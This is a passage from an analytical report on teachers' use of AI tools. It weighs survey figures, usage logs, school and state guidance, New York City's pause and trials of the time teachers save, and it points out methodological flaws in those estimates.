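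Counting private use raises the figure further. Morning Consult surveyed educators in July 2026, just before Gallup, and both samples were of "K-12 educators". Morning Consult found that 84% of educators had used AI tools, compared with 65% of parents, so its question almost certainly covered more than schoolwork. A teacher who asks a chatbot for recipes would count. Its sample was also broad. Only 626 of the 1,019 respondents were classroom teachers, and the others included principals, district leaders and curriculum specialists. They spend much of their day writing, and RAND found that nearly 60% of principals already used AI for their work in 2023-24, compared with only about a quarter of teachers.

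Surveys of an online business's customers are also likely to give higher figures. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) reported on a poll of 11,500 educators worldwide by TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials. Teachers who already look for worksheets online are the most likely to try a program that writes them. The 80% consists of 22% who had tried AI only once or twice and 58% who had used it more than that. The poll also found more AI use among educators who described their stress as high. One of them, in California, had never used AI before but "had to turn to it to survive lesson planning".

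Survey figures have depended on what counts as AI since the first surveys. The California School Boards Association's blog post *Teachers slow to embrace AI* reports that 80% of the teachers RAND counted as AI users in 2023 used virtual learning platforms and 61% used adaptive learning systems, which RAND's researchers thought schools had mostly bought and assigned to teachers. Only 53% used chatbots. Since AI users made up 18% of all teachers, about one teacher in ten was using a chatbot (0.53 × 0.18 = 0.095). Using the 18% as a starting point for the spread of ChatGPT in schools would therefore make that starting point almost twice as high as it should be.

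### What the repeated surveys show

To measure change, a pollster has to ask the same question of the same kind of people more than once. Among the American surveys of teachers, Education Week's does this best, with three figures over three years on one scale of answers. Its figure rose 29 points, from 32% to 61%, which is far too large a rise to be chance. Even if only 400 teachers had answered each time, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±7 points.

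RAND's figures show the same general pattern, with a smaller rise between 2023 and 2024 and a larger one by 2025. Together, the two series make it very likely that AI use among American teachers grew steeply in the year or so before spring 2025. Gallup's first survey came after most of that growth.

Part of the rise may reflect changes in software rather than in what teachers do. Waymond Jackson, president of an education nonprofit, told Langreo that AI is now embedded in common tools and "teachers don't have to go looking for it". Google, Microsoft, Canva and Khan Academy have added generative AI, which writes text or makes images, to products teachers already used. In the Center's survey, 24% of teachers said AI had been added automatically to an education tool they were using. A teacher with the same habits in 2024 and 2025 could therefore have answered "no" the first time and "a little"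 the second.

Small changes in wording can also make use appear to grow. In 2024 the Center asked special education teachers whether they had used "ChatGPT or another generative AI platform" for individualized education programs, the legally required plans for pupils with disabilities. In 2025 it asked more generally about AI that helps with those plans, and also mentioned a second type of plan. The share rose from 39% to 57%. Laird and colleagues note the change in a footnote, but readers won't see it if the two percentages are copied into a chart. Other surveys show strong growth at the time, so some of the 18-point rise is probably real, but nobody can say how much.

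The Walton Family Foundation's own polling isn't a continuous series either, because another firm tracked technology in schools for the foundation before it worked with Gallup on teachers' use of AI. In May 2024 that firm reported that more teachers, parents and students were using AI regularly than a year before (Walton Family Foundation, 2024). Combining those results with Gallup's would make it hard to separate changes in behaviour from the effects of changing pollsters.

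There is less evidence after 2025. Education Week surveyed 651 teachers in February and March 2026. *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026) reported on their training and their eagerness to learn about AI, but gave no new figure for use. The share with at least some training had reached 58%, up from 50% the previous autumn. Training tends to encourage use, so this suggests further growth, but the evidence is weak because teachers can attend a workshop and not use AI afterwards. In the same survey, 13% said they were not at all eager to learn about using AI in their teaching, and another 24% were only slightly eager.

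There may also be a limit to how far use can spread soon. In Education Week's 2025 data, 61% of teachers used AI, while 21% had never used it and did not plan to. If the remaining teachers, about 18%, all started using it and nobody else changed their mind, use would reach 79%.

Two sources do report large increases in more recent surveys. *The Educator Confidence Report Findings You Might Have Scrolled Past*, from the educational publisher HMH, reports that educators' use of AI rose from 67% to 80% between rounds of the company's survey. HMH sells classroom products, so it has a reason to present AI as the future, but a survey that is biased in the same way each time can still detect a rise. In the United Kingdom, the YouGov figure of around 80% was double that of a year earlier. Wespieser's results are consistent with that increase, with a majority of British teachers using AI weekly by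 autumn 2025 and 12% never having used it. However, British schools may be adopting AI on a different timeline from American ones, and Illingworth doesn't specify how often counts as "regularly".

By contrast, among surveys that recruit American teachers at random, Gallup found that 60% had used AI in spring 2025 and 59% in summer 2026, and Ipsos found 62% in between. Ipsos set no time limit, so its figure includes teachers who had tried AI in 2023 and given it up, and it has a margin of error of ±5 points. If use had kept rising at the pace of Education Week's last two figures, about nine in ten teachers would have been using AI by 2026, but neither pollster found a share near that. The share of American teachers who use AI at all has most likely grown much more slowly since spring 2025 than in the year before.

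That share doesn't measure how often they use AI. A teacher who tried a chatbot once in 2024-25 and used one every day in 2025-26 counts as one user in both years. Malek Ash reported that 32% of teachers used AI at least weekly in 2024-25. Ipsos put the figure at 54% a year later, which looks like a large increase.

Differences in the questions exaggerate the gap between the two surveys' results, however. Gallup asked about nine tasks separately and counted teachers as weekly users only if they used AI for at least one of those tasks weekly. Someone who made a quiz with AI one week and wrote to parents with it the next might not qualify. Ipsos asked teachers how many days per school week they used AI on average, from 0 to 5, so a teacher who used it every other week had to round to 0 or 1.

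On the Ipsos question, only 31% of teachers entered two days or more, about the same as Gallup's 32%, and another 22% entered one. If half of the teachers who entered one day were true weekly users, the weekly share would be about 42%, ten points above the 2025 figure. So although the share of users has hardly moved, regular use has probably grown, but by less than comparing 32% with 54% suggests.

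## What do teachers use AI for, and what guidance do they get?

Teachers use AI mostly to prepare lessons and materials, and much less often to grade work or to teach. In its 2025 survey of public school teachers, Gallup asked those who had used AI how often they used it for each of nine tasks. The following shares of all teachers used it at least once a month in 2024-25:

- Preparing to teach: 37%
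- Making worksheets: 33%
- Adapting materials to students' needs: 28%
- Administrative work: 28%
- Making assessments: 25%
- Grading: 16%
- One-on-one instruction: 14%
- Analysing student data: 12%

These eight percentages add up to 193, so the average teacher used AI monthly for about two of the tasks. Only 60% had used AI at all, so the average among users was about three tasks (1.93 / 0.60 = 3.2). Some of the tasks overlap. A teacher who makes a worksheet for a lesson is also preparing to teach, and could report both.

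In the most common uses, the teacher sees the AI's output before students do and can discard it. Grading is harder to hand over, because the teacher has to enter students' work into the tool and a wrong mark can hurt a student. Students seem to make a similar distinction. In another survey that Gallup cites, 51% of K-12 students thought teachers should be free to plan lessons with AI and 20% disagreed, while for grading 39% agreed and 31% disagreed.

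Preparation also ranks first in newer polls. THE Journal reports that creating instructional resources was the most common use in TPT's 2026 poll, although TPT's customers come to its website for such resources. In the NPR/Ipsos poll, more than twice as many teachers used AI weekly for preparation and administration as used it during lessons. These categories are too broad to show whether any task on Gallup's list has become more common since 2025.

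### One reading passage at three levels

Suppose a 7th-grade history teacher wants her class to read a 600-word article about the Dust Bowl, the dust storms that ruined farms on the American plains in the 1930s. Most of the class can read it, but eight students read two or three years below grade level and four are still learning English. She needs to make two easier versions, a practice teachers call differentiation, and writing and laying them out by hand might take her 50 minutes.

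She pastes the article into a chatbot and asks for two versions, one of about 450 words and one of about 300. She asks it to keep the paragraphs in the same order in both, so that the class can discuss the article together, and to explain "drought", "topsoil" and "erosion". She describes the two groups of readers without naming any pupil. Nearly all the time she saves comes from this step, since she writes the request in five minutes and the chatbot returns both texts in under a minute.

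Then she has to check 750 words of new text against the original. The original gives two causes for the Dust Bowl, drought and farmers ploughing up the grassland, but the shortest version mentions only the drought. The longer one still has the word "unprecedented", and one of its questions is about a paragraph that the chatbot cut. Finding these problems takes ten minutes. She spends three minutes asking for corrections and another four rereading, since a chatbot may change neighbouring sentences when it fixes one. Layout and printing take another five minutes.

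The total is 28 minutes, so she has saved 22. These times are illustrative, but checking and correcting take 17 of the 28 minutes. If she skipped them, she would save 39 minutes instead of 22, but four pupils would learn half of the explanation. Those pupils are also the least likely to notice what is missing, because they never read the full article.

Checking would take longer the first time, or in a subject she knew less well. *What Teachers Want From Generative AI Professional Learning* (Nucci, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 60 educators. They said they gained confidence by trying a tool, getting poor output, revising the request and trying again, rather than by watching someone else use it. A beginner may therefore spend more time on the first passage than she would have spent writing it herself.

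### Logged use of one tool

Survey answers depend on what teachers remember and choose to report, whereas logs record what they did, though usually with only one product. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses logs from Colleague AI, a platform for teachers whose main feature is a chatbot named Claire. The logs cover 12 rural, suburban and urban school districts in Washington State from 1 September to 31 December 2025. Teachers chose whether to use the tool.

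In September, 1,438 teachers used the platform. By the end of December, 2,891 had used it at least once, or nearly 30% of the teachers in the 12 districts. Esbenshade and colleagues calculated that percentage from federal counts of full-time-equivalent teachers. Using the 18,112 teacher accounts in the platform's own class lists would give a rate of only 16%, but districts often create accounts for people who aren't active classroom teachers. The federal counts treat two half-time teachers as one, so the true share of individual teachers is probably a little under 30%.

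By 31 March 2026, 4,644 people had used the tool, which would be almost half of the teachers on the same count. The figure is cumulative, so it cannot fall when people stop using the tool.

The average user had 12 sessions in the four months and spent 3.7 hours on the platform, or roughly 13 minutes a week. A session lasted about 18 minutes, which is enough time to produce most of the Dust Bowl handout but not to finish checking it. The researchers measured time from the first to the last interaction in each session, so their figures exclude any time a teacher later spent correcting a printout by hand.

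A minority of users accounts for much of that average. Esbenshade and colleagues linked roughly 500 users to their pupils' records. About half of these were light users, with one to four sessions, and 20% were frequent users, with 21 or more. If half of all users had at most four sessions, the other half must have averaged at least 20 for the overall average to be 12.

If the 20% held across all 12 districts, about 6% of their teachers would have used Colleague AI more than once a week (0.20 × 0.30). This is compatible with the much higher 32% who reported weekly AI use to Gallup, because the logs leave out every other AI tool. Esbenshade and colleagues cite a national survey from May 2025 in which 44% of science and mathematics teachers used ChatGPT. A teacher who opened Colleague AI twice and ChatGPT every morning would appear in the logs as a light user. A teacher who started using the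 platform in December also had little chance to reach 21 sessions.

In one district, 57% of teachers tried the platform, but the typical user there had fewer sessions than the typical user in any other district.

Lesson planning made up between 60% and 99% of use in every district, which appears consistent with Gallup's ranking of the tasks. These shares may be too high, because Esbenshade and colleagues sorted use by feature and counted all conversations with Claire as lesson planning. Even a request to write to a parent about missing homework would count. The researchers acknowledge that their categories overlap.

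The text of teachers' messages is a better guide to what they wanted. Their requests were most often about planning and explaining core concepts, followed by assessment. Frequent users were more likely than others to follow up on a reply and to draft messages to families or colleagues.

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues had earlier classified more than 140,000 messages from the platform in *Decoding Instructional Dialogue* (2025). They compared a language model's judgements with those of human coders, then had the model sort the conversations. Teaching practice came up in 80% of conversations, creating or adapting content in 76%, assessment and feedback in 47%, particular students' needs in 43% and other professional duties in 34%. The average conversation fell into almost three of these categories. For example, a request for a Dust Bowl text for English learners, with a short quiz, would fall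 into at least three.

Both the logs and the surveys show that teachers use AI mainly for planning and materials. The results differ more on assessment. It came up in almost half of the conversations, but only 25% of teachers told Gallup that they made assessments with AI each month and 16% that they graded with it. Much of that difference arises because a few enthusiastic teachers can produce a large share of the conversations, but each counts only once in a survey.

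In the logs, 13% of users whose classes had the widest range of test scores were frequent users, compared with 23% of those whose classes had the narrowest range. This is surprising because teachers with mixed classes would seem to have the most use for texts at several levels. If each group contained about 150 users, the margin of error on the ten-point difference would be roughly nine points, so the difference could be little more than chance. Another possible explanation is that teachers with mixed classes have less time to learn a new tool.

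The developer, Colleague AI, produced the report jointly with a University of Washington research group, supplied the usage data, and employed or was affiliated with five of the nine authors, one of whom also worked at the university. Federal research grants paid for much of the work. The company has little reason to miscount sessions, and the report includes the unflattering finding that many teachers barely used the product. The company's interest is easier to see in how the report interprets the data. The report treats the chatbot's coverage of more teaching topics than the requests as a strength, but a long reply will usually touch on more topics than a short question.

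### What schools tell teachers

In early 2026, Gallup asked public school teachers what guidance they had received on using AI for ten tasks. Malek Ash and Senseman counted written policies and official guidance as formal, and conversations and shared norms as informal. They found that 18% of teachers had formal guidance, 48% had only informal guidance and 34% had none.

The 18% includes everyone with formal guidance on at least one of the ten tasks, such as a teacher whose district has a written rule only about grading. For any single task, fewer than one teacher in ten had formal guidance.

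Teachers most often lack guidance on AI for work that directly affects individual pupils. Gallup found that 69% had received no guidance of any kind on using it for one-on-one instruction or tutoring, and 58% had received none on grading and feedback, compared with 47% for making assignments and other class materials. Each percentage covers only teachers whose job included the task, so those who never tutor do not inflate the 69%.

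Even teachers who receive guidance often aren't told whether to use AI. Of those with guidance on grading, 36% said it encouraged AI use, 10% said it discouraged it and 54% said it did neither. Including the 58% who had no guidance, about 15% of all teachers who grade were encouraged to use AI, 4% were discouraged and 81% were neither encouraged nor discouraged.

Encouragement was most common for the tasks that teachers already used AI for:

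| Task | Teachers using AI for it at least monthly, 2025 | Teachers with guidance who say it encourages AI use, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing to teach | 37% | 53% |
| Making worksheets | 33% | 54% |
| Adapting materials | 28% | 58% |
| Grading | 16% | 36% |
| One-on-one instruction | 14% | 35% |

Teachers may be following their schools' advice, or schools may be approving what teachers were already doing. Both may also have concluded that preparing worksheets is a safer first use of AI than preparing report cards.

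Formal guidance is more favourable to AI than informal guidance. For making student materials, 69% of teachers with formal guidance said it encouraged AI use, compared with 51% of those with informal guidance, and Malek Ash and Senseman found generally the same pattern for other tasks. The formal group is small, but even if it contained only 100 teachers, the margin of error on the 18-point difference would be about ±11 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A district that writes a policy has often just bought an AI product and wants its staff to use it, while a principal with doubts may only mention them at a staff meeting.

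Guidance is also less common in poorer schools. Gallup found that 49% of teachers had some guidance on using AI to make worksheets and assignments in schools where more than three quarters of students receive subsidised lunches, compared with 59% in schools where at most one quarter do.

### Training and state rules

More teachers have had AI training than formal guidance. In Education Week's surveys, the share of teachers with no AI training fell from almost 60% in October 2024 to 42% by early 2026. Heubeck reports that 22% had attended several sessions and 9% had ongoing training, so the other 27%, nearly half of those with any training, had presumably attended only one session.

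Training often begins with the tasks at the top of Gallup's list. Heubeck describes a Connecticut high school where administrators first showed teachers how to use AI for lesson plans, scheduling and emails to parents. The principal said it had been harder to move on to using AI in the teaching itself.

The educators Nucci interviewed wanted time throughout a whole school year to work on their own lessons with colleagues in the same subject. Nucci works for WestEd, a nonprofit that offers such training to districts, so his employer could benefit from this recommendation. The recommendation is still plausible, because a mathematics teacher and a kindergarten teacher need to look for very different mistakes.

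State governments mostly leave the rules to districts. *Leading Through Uncertainty* (Harrison, Pangelinan and Dusseault, 2026), a Center on Reinventing Public Education (CRPE) survey of state education agency officials, found that voluntary guidance was among the most common state actions. Only 7 of 28 states and territories had issued binding rules for districts or planned to. In a review of 20 states that had acted early on AI, CRPE (2026) found that 16 issued guidance and 18 offered professional learning.

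The way CRPE chose its sample may help explain why those numbers seem inconsistent with the 18% of teachers who have formal guidance. CRPE chose the 20 states because they were already active, and the officials who answered its survey were probably more enthusiastic than most. State guidance is also usually addressed to districts, which can ignore it or adopt it without telling teachers. A teacher could therefore truthfully tell Gallup that she had received no guidance even if her state had a detailed AI framework.

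Ohio and Tennessee require districts to adopt AI policies, with a deadline of 1 July 2026 in Ohio. Utah has focused on training, and Harrison and colleagues report that it has trained more than 6,500 educators. Massachusetts offers teachers a certificate for completing an online course, and Virginia trains people to train others in their own districts.

Utah encourages teachers to plan with AI. But a state law passed in 2026 bans schools from using it to grade student work, according to Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* Meanwhile, developers are expanding AI grading, and Colleague AI added a new grading feature to its chatbot in early 2026.

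Schools of education are starting to teach future teachers about AI. In 2024, CRPE's *AI is Evolving, but Teacher Prep is Lagging* reported that, with few exceptions, these schools were only beginning to add AI to their courses. By November 2026, schools of education across the country were offering a growing number of classes on the benefits and drawbacks of using AI in teaching, according to Education Week's *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* (2026).

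Teacher education still has no common curriculum on AI. The American Association of Colleges for Teacher Education, which represents more than 500 programmes, published a framework in August 2026. *How Should AI Shape Teacher Education?* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the framework covers ethics, classroom practice, AI's errors and effects on thinking, and professional judgement, but sets no standards. Anne Tapp Jaksa, who helped write the framework, said that a polished lesson plan may no longer show colleges that a student teacher can reason about a lesson, because AI can generate the plan.

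The association also wants people who object to AI to be able to earn a teaching licence without using it. That could affect a fair number of students. *Here's What Aspiring Teachers Think of Using AI for Instruction* (Klein, 2026) reports that many aspiring teachers doubt the value of AI tools for their future work. By contrast, Sparks writes that much of the more than $1.7 billion in federal teacher-training grants now gives priority to preparing educators to use AI.

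### New York City's pause

On 2 September 2026 New York City, the largest school district in the country, announced a pause on generative AI for the 2026-27 school year. It covers students from 2-K, a programme for two-year-olds, through 8th grade. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), from the NYC Mayor's Office, puts the number affected at nearly 600,000, about two thirds of the city's public school students. High schools may run pilots for at most 50,000 students. Los Angeles announced on the same day that no student could use AI on district-owned devices during the school year.

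The New York pause does not apply to teachers' own use. According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, staff may continue to use approved tools for lesson planning and operational tasks. They may not use AI for grading, monitoring behaviour, or decisions about students such as placement and promotion. Taitt writes in *No AI until high school* that teachers may, for example, use AI to translate materials and draft messages, but not to write special education plans.

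Chancellor Kamar Samuels said the guidelines for teachers had not changed. Klein reports that guidance from March already barred teachers from using AI to determine a student's grade but let them use it with caution to plan lessons, write to families or analyse student data. A New York teacher could therefore still produce the three Dust Bowl texts herself with a city-approved tool, though New York City Public Schools holds her responsible for their accuracy. In most cases she could not have her 7th graders ask a chatbot to simplify the article, but the city makes exceptions for students with disabilities and English learners.

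The pause affects teachers indirectly because the city is switching off the generative AI in roughly 38 other classroom products and will remove any product whose AI can't be switched off. The affected products include Amira Learning, a widely used reading program, according to Klein. A 2nd-grade teacher who relied on Amira to listen to pupils read will have to do more of the listening herself or find another tool.

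The pause could also change survey results. A teacher whose only AI was a program her pupils used might have answered yes to Gallup for 2025-26 and would answer no for 2026-27. The effect would be limited, because the pause covers only generative AI and many adaptive programs choose exercises without it. The pause cannot have affected the 59%, which describes the school year before it began.

### Does guidance raise use?

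In Gallup's 2025 survey, 19% of teachers worked at a school with an AI policy. Of those teachers, 70% had used AI, compared with 60% at schools without a policy. Policies might increase use by reassuring nervous teachers that AI is allowed. But a principal who likes AI may well write a policy, buy an AI tool and hire teachers who like it too, in which case the policy itself might contribute very little.

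A third possible explanation for part of the ten-point gap is that using AI makes teachers aware of their school's policy. If 19% of teachers had a policy and 70% of them used AI, about 58% of all other teachers must have used it for the overall figure to be 60%. That is lower than the 60% at schools without a policy, probably because some teachers didn't know whether their school had one and used AI less than either of the other groups. People who never use AI have little reason to read the rules about it.

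Even if policies caused the whole gap, giving every school a policy would raise use to about 70%, a much smaller increase than Education Week recorded between 2024 and 2025.

Training is a more plausible explanation. In Langreo's (2026) report on that rise, professional development came first among the causes that experts named. But the share of teachers with any training rose only about ten points, from a little over 40% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025, while use rose by 29 points. Even if every newly trained teacher had started using AI because of the training, that would explain only about a third of the growth. Longer or better training for teachers who already had some may also have contributed.

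Gallup found in 2025 that 52% of teachers had taught themselves about AI, while 31% had received training from their school or district. Since 60% had used AI, at least 29% of all teachers, or nearly half of those who had used it, had done so without such training.

Districts keener on AI are more likely to offer teachers training. Learning Forward's *Data points* (2025) reports CRPE's finding that 86% of districts it considered early adopters of AI offered teachers training in 2025-26, up from 63% the year before. The group grew from 40 districts to 79, so the two figures cover different sets of districts. The 86% is still well above what teachers report nationally, which suggests that enthusiasm often comes before training. If so, comparing trained with untrained teachers would overstate the effect of training.

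Guidance probably affects which tasks teachers use AI for more than whether they use it. A clear ban on AI grading, such as Utah's or New York City's, should reduce that use even if teachers keep planning lessons with a chatbot. Encouraging teachers to adapt reading passages with AI could make that use more common. Neither change would necessarily show up in an overall figure like the 59%.

Ohio offers a better test, because its law required even indifferent districts to have policies. Researchers could compare the change in AI use there after July 2026 with the change in similar states that had no such law. They would need a survey designed for the purpose, because a national sample the size of Gallup's would include only about 70 educators from Ohio. The margin of error would be about 12 points, which is too large to detect an effect of the size that the 2025 figures suggest.

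## How much time does AI save a teacher?

The October 2026 survey asked AI users whether they had saved time, but not how much. The best-known estimate in hours comes from Gallup's 2025 survey of public school teachers. Those who used AI at least weekly reported saving an average of 5.9 hours a week, which Gallup converted into six weeks over a school year. Two randomised trials in England found much smaller savings, of 25 minutes a week in 2024 and 49 minutes in 2025. The trials measured only lesson preparation, whereas Gallup also counted grading and paperwork, but that difference explains only part of the gap.

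### From half hours to six weeks

Gallup calculated the 5.9 hours from answers about individual tasks. For each of the nine tasks that they did with AI at least monthly, teachers said whether it saved time, took more time or had no effect. Those who reported a difference then estimated it in hours per week, to the nearest half hour. Malek Ash reports that between 60% and 84% of users said AI saved time, depending on the task, and at most 7% said it took longer.

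Gallup added up the time each teacher reported saving on six of the nine tasks: making worksheets, making assessments, adapting materials, grading and feedback, analysing student data, and administrative work. It subtracted any time AI added and counted "no effect" as zero. A teacher who saved two hours on worksheets and one and a half on administration, but lost half an hour on grading, would have a total saving of three hours. Gallup left out the other three tasks, including preparing to teach, to avoid counting the same time twice. It also trimmed the highest and lowest 2.5% of the estimates for each task, because some people enter impossible numbers, such as more hours saved than they work in a week.

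The average for weekly users came to 5.9 hours. Gallup turned that into weeks using the average teacher's contract, which covers 37.4 weeks a year and 37.5 hours a week:

5.9 hours × 37.4 weeks = 220.66 hours a year

220.66 hours ÷ 37.5 hours = 5.9 weeks

The arithmetic is correct, but the two contract figures almost cancel out, so any number of hours saved a week becomes about the same number of weeks a year. "Six weeks" sounds like more than "six hours a week" but adds no information. The six-week estimate also assumes that teachers save as much time in the first week of school as they reported saving in March and April. Gallup's own figure for the average working week is 50 hours, so 220.66 hours is only 4.4 weeks of the work teachers actually do.

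### The average for all teachers

Weekly users made up only 32% of teachers in 2025. Those who used AI monthly reported saving 2.9 hours a week, and non-users saved nothing. Multiplying each group's saving by its share gives an average for all teachers:

| Group | Share of teachers | Hours saved per week | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 32% | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Less frequent users | 28% | 2.9 | 0.8 |
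| Non-users | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| All teachers | 100% | – | 2.7 |

The average of 2.7 hours is probably too high. The 28% includes teachers who used AI only once every few months, but Gallup asked about time saved only for tasks done at least monthly. If half of that 28% used AI that rarely and saved no time, the average would fall to 2.3 hours.

Gallup's comparison of schools implies a still lower average of about 1.8 hours per teacher. Gallup found an average saving of 2.3 hours in schools with an AI policy and 1.7 hours in schools without one, and only 19% of teachers said their school had a policy (0.19 × 2.3 + 0.81 × 1.7 ≈ 1.8). Weekly users' savings alone should produce a slightly higher average. One possible reason for the gap is that Gallup left some weekly users out of the 5.9-hour average but counted them as zero in the school averages. A teacher who used AI every week only to prepare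 lessons, for example, would have no estimate for any of the six tasks.

Even if every teacher estimated the time correctly, the average saving in 2024-25 was about 1.8 to 2.7 hours a week, less than half the headline figure.

### Do AI policies save time?

By Gallup's figures, teachers save 35% more time in schools with a policy (2.3 hours) than in schools without one (1.7 hours), but Gallup describes the saving as 26% greater. The 26% seems to come from dividing the 0.6-hour difference by 2.3 instead of 1.7, which gives how much *less* teachers save in schools without a policy. Rounding can't explain the error, since even 2.25 is 29% more than 1.75.

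The Walton Family Foundation's *The AI Dividend* (2025), the press release for the survey, repeats the 26% under the heading "School Policies Drive Adoption — and Impact". That is a causal claim, which the survey cannot support for either AI use or time savings. About half of the difference comes from the higher share of users in schools with a policy, 70% compared with 60%. The other half comes from a larger saving per user, about 3.3 hours compared with 2.8. Schools with a policy may pay for better tools, or may have more teachers who use AI every day.

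Chance could also explain much of the gap. Only about 420 teachers in the sample worked in schools with a policy. If teachers' time savings had a standard deviation of four hours, the margin of error on the 0.6-hour difference would be about half an hour.

### Where the 5.9 hours could go wrong

Sampling error matters less for the 5.9-hour figure. About 710 teachers in the sample were weekly users, so even with a standard deviation of eight hours, the margin of error would be less than an hour. Gallup also asked for a number instead of offering ranges such as "one to three hours", which would have required guessing where in the range each person fell.

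But rounding to the half hour can inflate small savings, especially across several tasks. Suppose a teacher saves ten minutes a week on each of four tasks, or 40 minutes in total. She is unlikely to enter zero for any of them, because she has just said that AI saves her time on each. If she enters half an hour for each task, the smallest saving she can report, her total becomes two hours.

The tasks can also overlap. The history teacher who used a chatbot to write two easier versions of a Dust Bowl article saved 22 minutes. She could reasonably report that saving under both "making worksheets" and "modifying student materials". If she rounded it up to half an hour each time, her 22 minutes would count as an hour.

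The figure of 2.9 hours a week for monthly users suggests another problem, because it amounts to about 12.5 hours a month. Someone who used AI once a month for each of three tasks would have to save around four hours each time. That's possible for a long exam or a term's worth of worksheets, but it's a lot for an ordinary handout. Many of these teachers may have reported what they saved per use instead of the weekly figure Gallup asked for. If they all used AI once a month and made this mistake, their true saving was about 40 minutes a week. Weekly users could have made the same mistake with tasks they did only monthly.

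Teachers also had to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. As with the 64%, they may have overlooked time spent on corrections. Alp Sungu, a Wharton School researcher who uses AI to make games and polls for his university classes, says he spends as much time improving the output as he saves. "It's not a time saver," he says in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. Gallup's calculation also has no separate entry for learning to use the tools, so a teacher who spent several evenings practising could leave that time out.

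An average can also hide how unevenly teachers benefit. If eight out of ten weekly users saved 3 hours and the other two saved 17.5, the average would be 5.9 hours, about twice what most of them saved. Gallup trimmed extreme answers for each task but not for the six-task total, so a teacher who gave a high but acceptable answer for every task could still have a very large total. In the 2026 NPR/Ipsos poll, most teachers who said AI saved them time put the saving at two hours a week or less.

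The method may also have missed some savings. It left out preparing to teach, the most common use of AI, which could exclude time saved on tasks such as planning a discussion that needs no worksheet. Some teachers may also have rounded ten minutes down to zero. But these errors are unlikely to offset the double counting and the confusion between weekly and monthly savings, so 5.9 hours is more likely to be too high than too low.

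### The 2024 trial of ChatGPT

An experiment can compare teachers who use AI with teachers who don't, instead of asking teachers to imagine a week without it. But few experiments have measured teachers' time. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a collection of more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence, very few of them about American teachers. The best evidence comes from England, where the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds research in schools, paid for two trials. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), a separate research organisation, evaluated both.

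*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier trial, which involved 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools and ran for ten weeks in the summer of 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 34 schools to each of two groups. Teachers in one group used ChatGPT to prepare lessons for Years 7 and 8 (ages 11 to 13) and received an online guide to using it. The others avoided all generative AI for those lessons. Assigning whole schools made it less likely that teachers in the comparison group would pick up AI-written worksheets from colleagues in the same department.

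Teachers recorded their preparation time each week in an online diary. In weeks six to ten, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, compared with 81.5 minutes for the comparison group, a difference of 25.3 minutes, or 31%. Starting the comparison in week six gave teachers time to get used to ChatGPT, but it also left out the time they spent learning to use it in the earlier weeks. A teacher who spent two hours learning to use the tool would need about five weeks to save that much time.

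The saving came from fairly light use. Poet and Aston's *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* reports that the average teacher taught about five hours of Year 7 and 8 science a week and used ChatGPT for around a third of those lessons. Teachers usually used it for one activity, such as a quiz, rather than the whole lesson, and rarely asked it to improve its first answer.

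The researchers also checked whether the faster work was worse. A panel of science teachers who didn't know the study's purpose ranked lesson materials from both groups, and the researchers found no evidence of a difference in quality. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the teachers in the study sent in fewer materials than the researchers had hoped and chose which ones to send, probably favoring their better work.

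The trial also shows why a comparison group matters. NFER's *Teacher Choices Trial Summaries* puts preparation time at about two hours a week when the trial began. By weeks six to ten, it had fallen to 81.5 minutes even in the group that avoided AI. Summer exams may have changed teachers' workload, or teachers may have overestimated their preparation time before they started keeping diaries. A before-and-after comparison of the ChatGPT group alone would have given a saving of about 64 minutes a week, two and a half times what the trial found.

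The ChatGPT result is mostly outdated as a measure of what AI can do, because teachers used ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time, which could not make images and is far weaker than today's models.

### A newer trial with a specialist tool

In October 2026, EEF published results from a larger trial of Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant. Aila comes from Oak National Academy, a government body that provides free teaching materials in England. A teacher chooses a year group, subject and topic, and Aila suggests a learning objective and activities based on the National Curriculum. The teacher can then edit these suggestions.

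EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* describes a trial with 464 teachers of pupils aged 7 to 11 in 108 schools. The teachers kept weekly diaries during the autumn term of 2025. Those encouraged to use Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, spent two and a half hours a week on preparation, while those told not to use it spent three hours and 19 minutes. The saving was 49 minutes, or about a quarter. EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that materials from the Aila group were no worse. EEF gave both trials a high rating for the security of their results.

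The smaller percentage saving than in the 2024 trial doesn't mean Aila was less useful, because the comparison group in the Aila trial could use any other AI tool. The 49 minutes is only the time Aila saved beyond those tools. For example, if teachers would have needed three hours and 40 minutes without AI, and the comparison group cut this to three hours and 19 minutes with ChatGPT, AI would have saved the Aila group 70 minutes in total, but the trial would still show 49.

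Teachers didn't use Aila much. About one in five of those encouraged to use it never tried it, and the group used it for around 7% of lessons in an average week. Use also declined over the ten weeks. EEF suggests this was partly because Aila is designed to plan lessons from scratch, while teachers often already have a lesson they can adapt.

Aila reduced preparation time by 24%, which is surprising because teachers used it for only 7% of lessons. Even if Aila eliminated all the work on those lessons, they would normally have to take about three and a half times as much preparation as the average lesson to account for that saving. If it only halved the work, they would have to take about seven times as much. The 2024 trial's result is also surprising, though less so, because ChatGPT cut preparation time by 31% when teachers used it for a single activity in a third of lessons.

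This is probably partly because preparation time varies greatly between lessons. A teacher who has slides for nine lessons but not the tenth may spend most of the week's preparation time on the tenth, which is when an AI tool is most useful. Teachers in the Aila trial found the tool particularly helpful for unfamiliar topics.

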